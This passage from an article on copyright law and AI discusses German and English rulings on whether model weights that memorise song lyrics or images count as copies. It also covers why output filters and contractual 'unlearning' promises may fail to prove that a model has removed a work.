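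OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models do not store or retain copies of their training data, and that training only adjusts their weights to reflect patterns. LG München I accepted that the weights hold no ordinary copy. But according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it found that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that storing them as probability values made no legal difference. The court therefore counted memorization in the weights as a reproduction, in addition to the lyrics that users saw. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. It allowed that responsibility might shift to a user who provokes an output, but not when the prompt is simple.

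The same court extended this reasoning to music in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates songs. Suno lost on most points, as reported in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the case involved six sample songs, and the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original. On this view, an output can show that the weights hold a song even if it doesn't match the song exactly.

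Shortly before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London took the opposite view in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The Freelance reports that the Suno decision directly contradicts the High Court's ruling on whether a model copies the works in its training data. Part of Getty's case also failed because the training took place outside the court's jurisdiction.

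The disagreement may be more about the word "copy" than about what models can do. A judge could accept that a set of weights can produce a recognizable picture and still hold that the weights are not a copy of it. But the definition a court adopts affects what a company must prove after a rights holder complains. If only outputs can infringe, a reliable filter might be sufficient, and output tests would measure infringement almost exactly. If the weights themselves infringe, it is not enough to show that the model doesn't output the work.

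The Munich court's comparison of outputs with the lyrics works well as proof that a model contains them, but it would be almost worthless as proof that OpenAI has complied with the court's order. The order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a model, but left it to the provider to prevent further infringement, perhaps through filters, licenses or retraining. If OpenAI installed a filter, the simple prompts that had proved memorization would return no lyrics, even though the weights that the court had ruled to be infringing would be unchanged.

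The first Munich ruling is not final. The court's database lists an appeal to Munich's higher regional court but gives no decision date. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, an early commentary, predicted that the EU's Court of Justice might eventually have to settle the issue.

All these cases began when somebody objected to an output. Holmen saw a false story, and GEMA saw lyrics. A person whose data a model retains but never outputs has no reason to complain and nothing to show a judge. The few decided cases therefore don't show how often models retain data without outputting it, or how a court would treat a company that said it had removed a work and offered as evidence a test in which the model didn't reproduce it.

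### Promises to remove songs

That question may reach a court through the music business. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), the lawyer and campaigner Chris Castle criticizes developers who assure musicians that a song can be removed from a model later. Castle warns that a contractual promise to remove works from future training is not the same as "proving that an existing model has actually forgotten them". Castle has also set up a public collection of research on the subject.

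Houghton quotes no developer making such an assurance, so the article is better evidence of what musicians fear than of what companies claim. Houghton also calls the promise "practically fiction", which goes too far. A company can always train a new model without a song, though it can't yet cheaply show that the old model has unlearned it.

Castle's distinction is still right, and it fits OpenAI's answer in the Irish case, where the company offered to filter future training runs but left the existing model unchanged. A songwriter who signs such a contract could also ask for a date by which the company will stop using every model it trained on the song. The contract could give an independent auditor access to the records of the next training run, because a filter alone could stop a model from reproducing the chorus on request.
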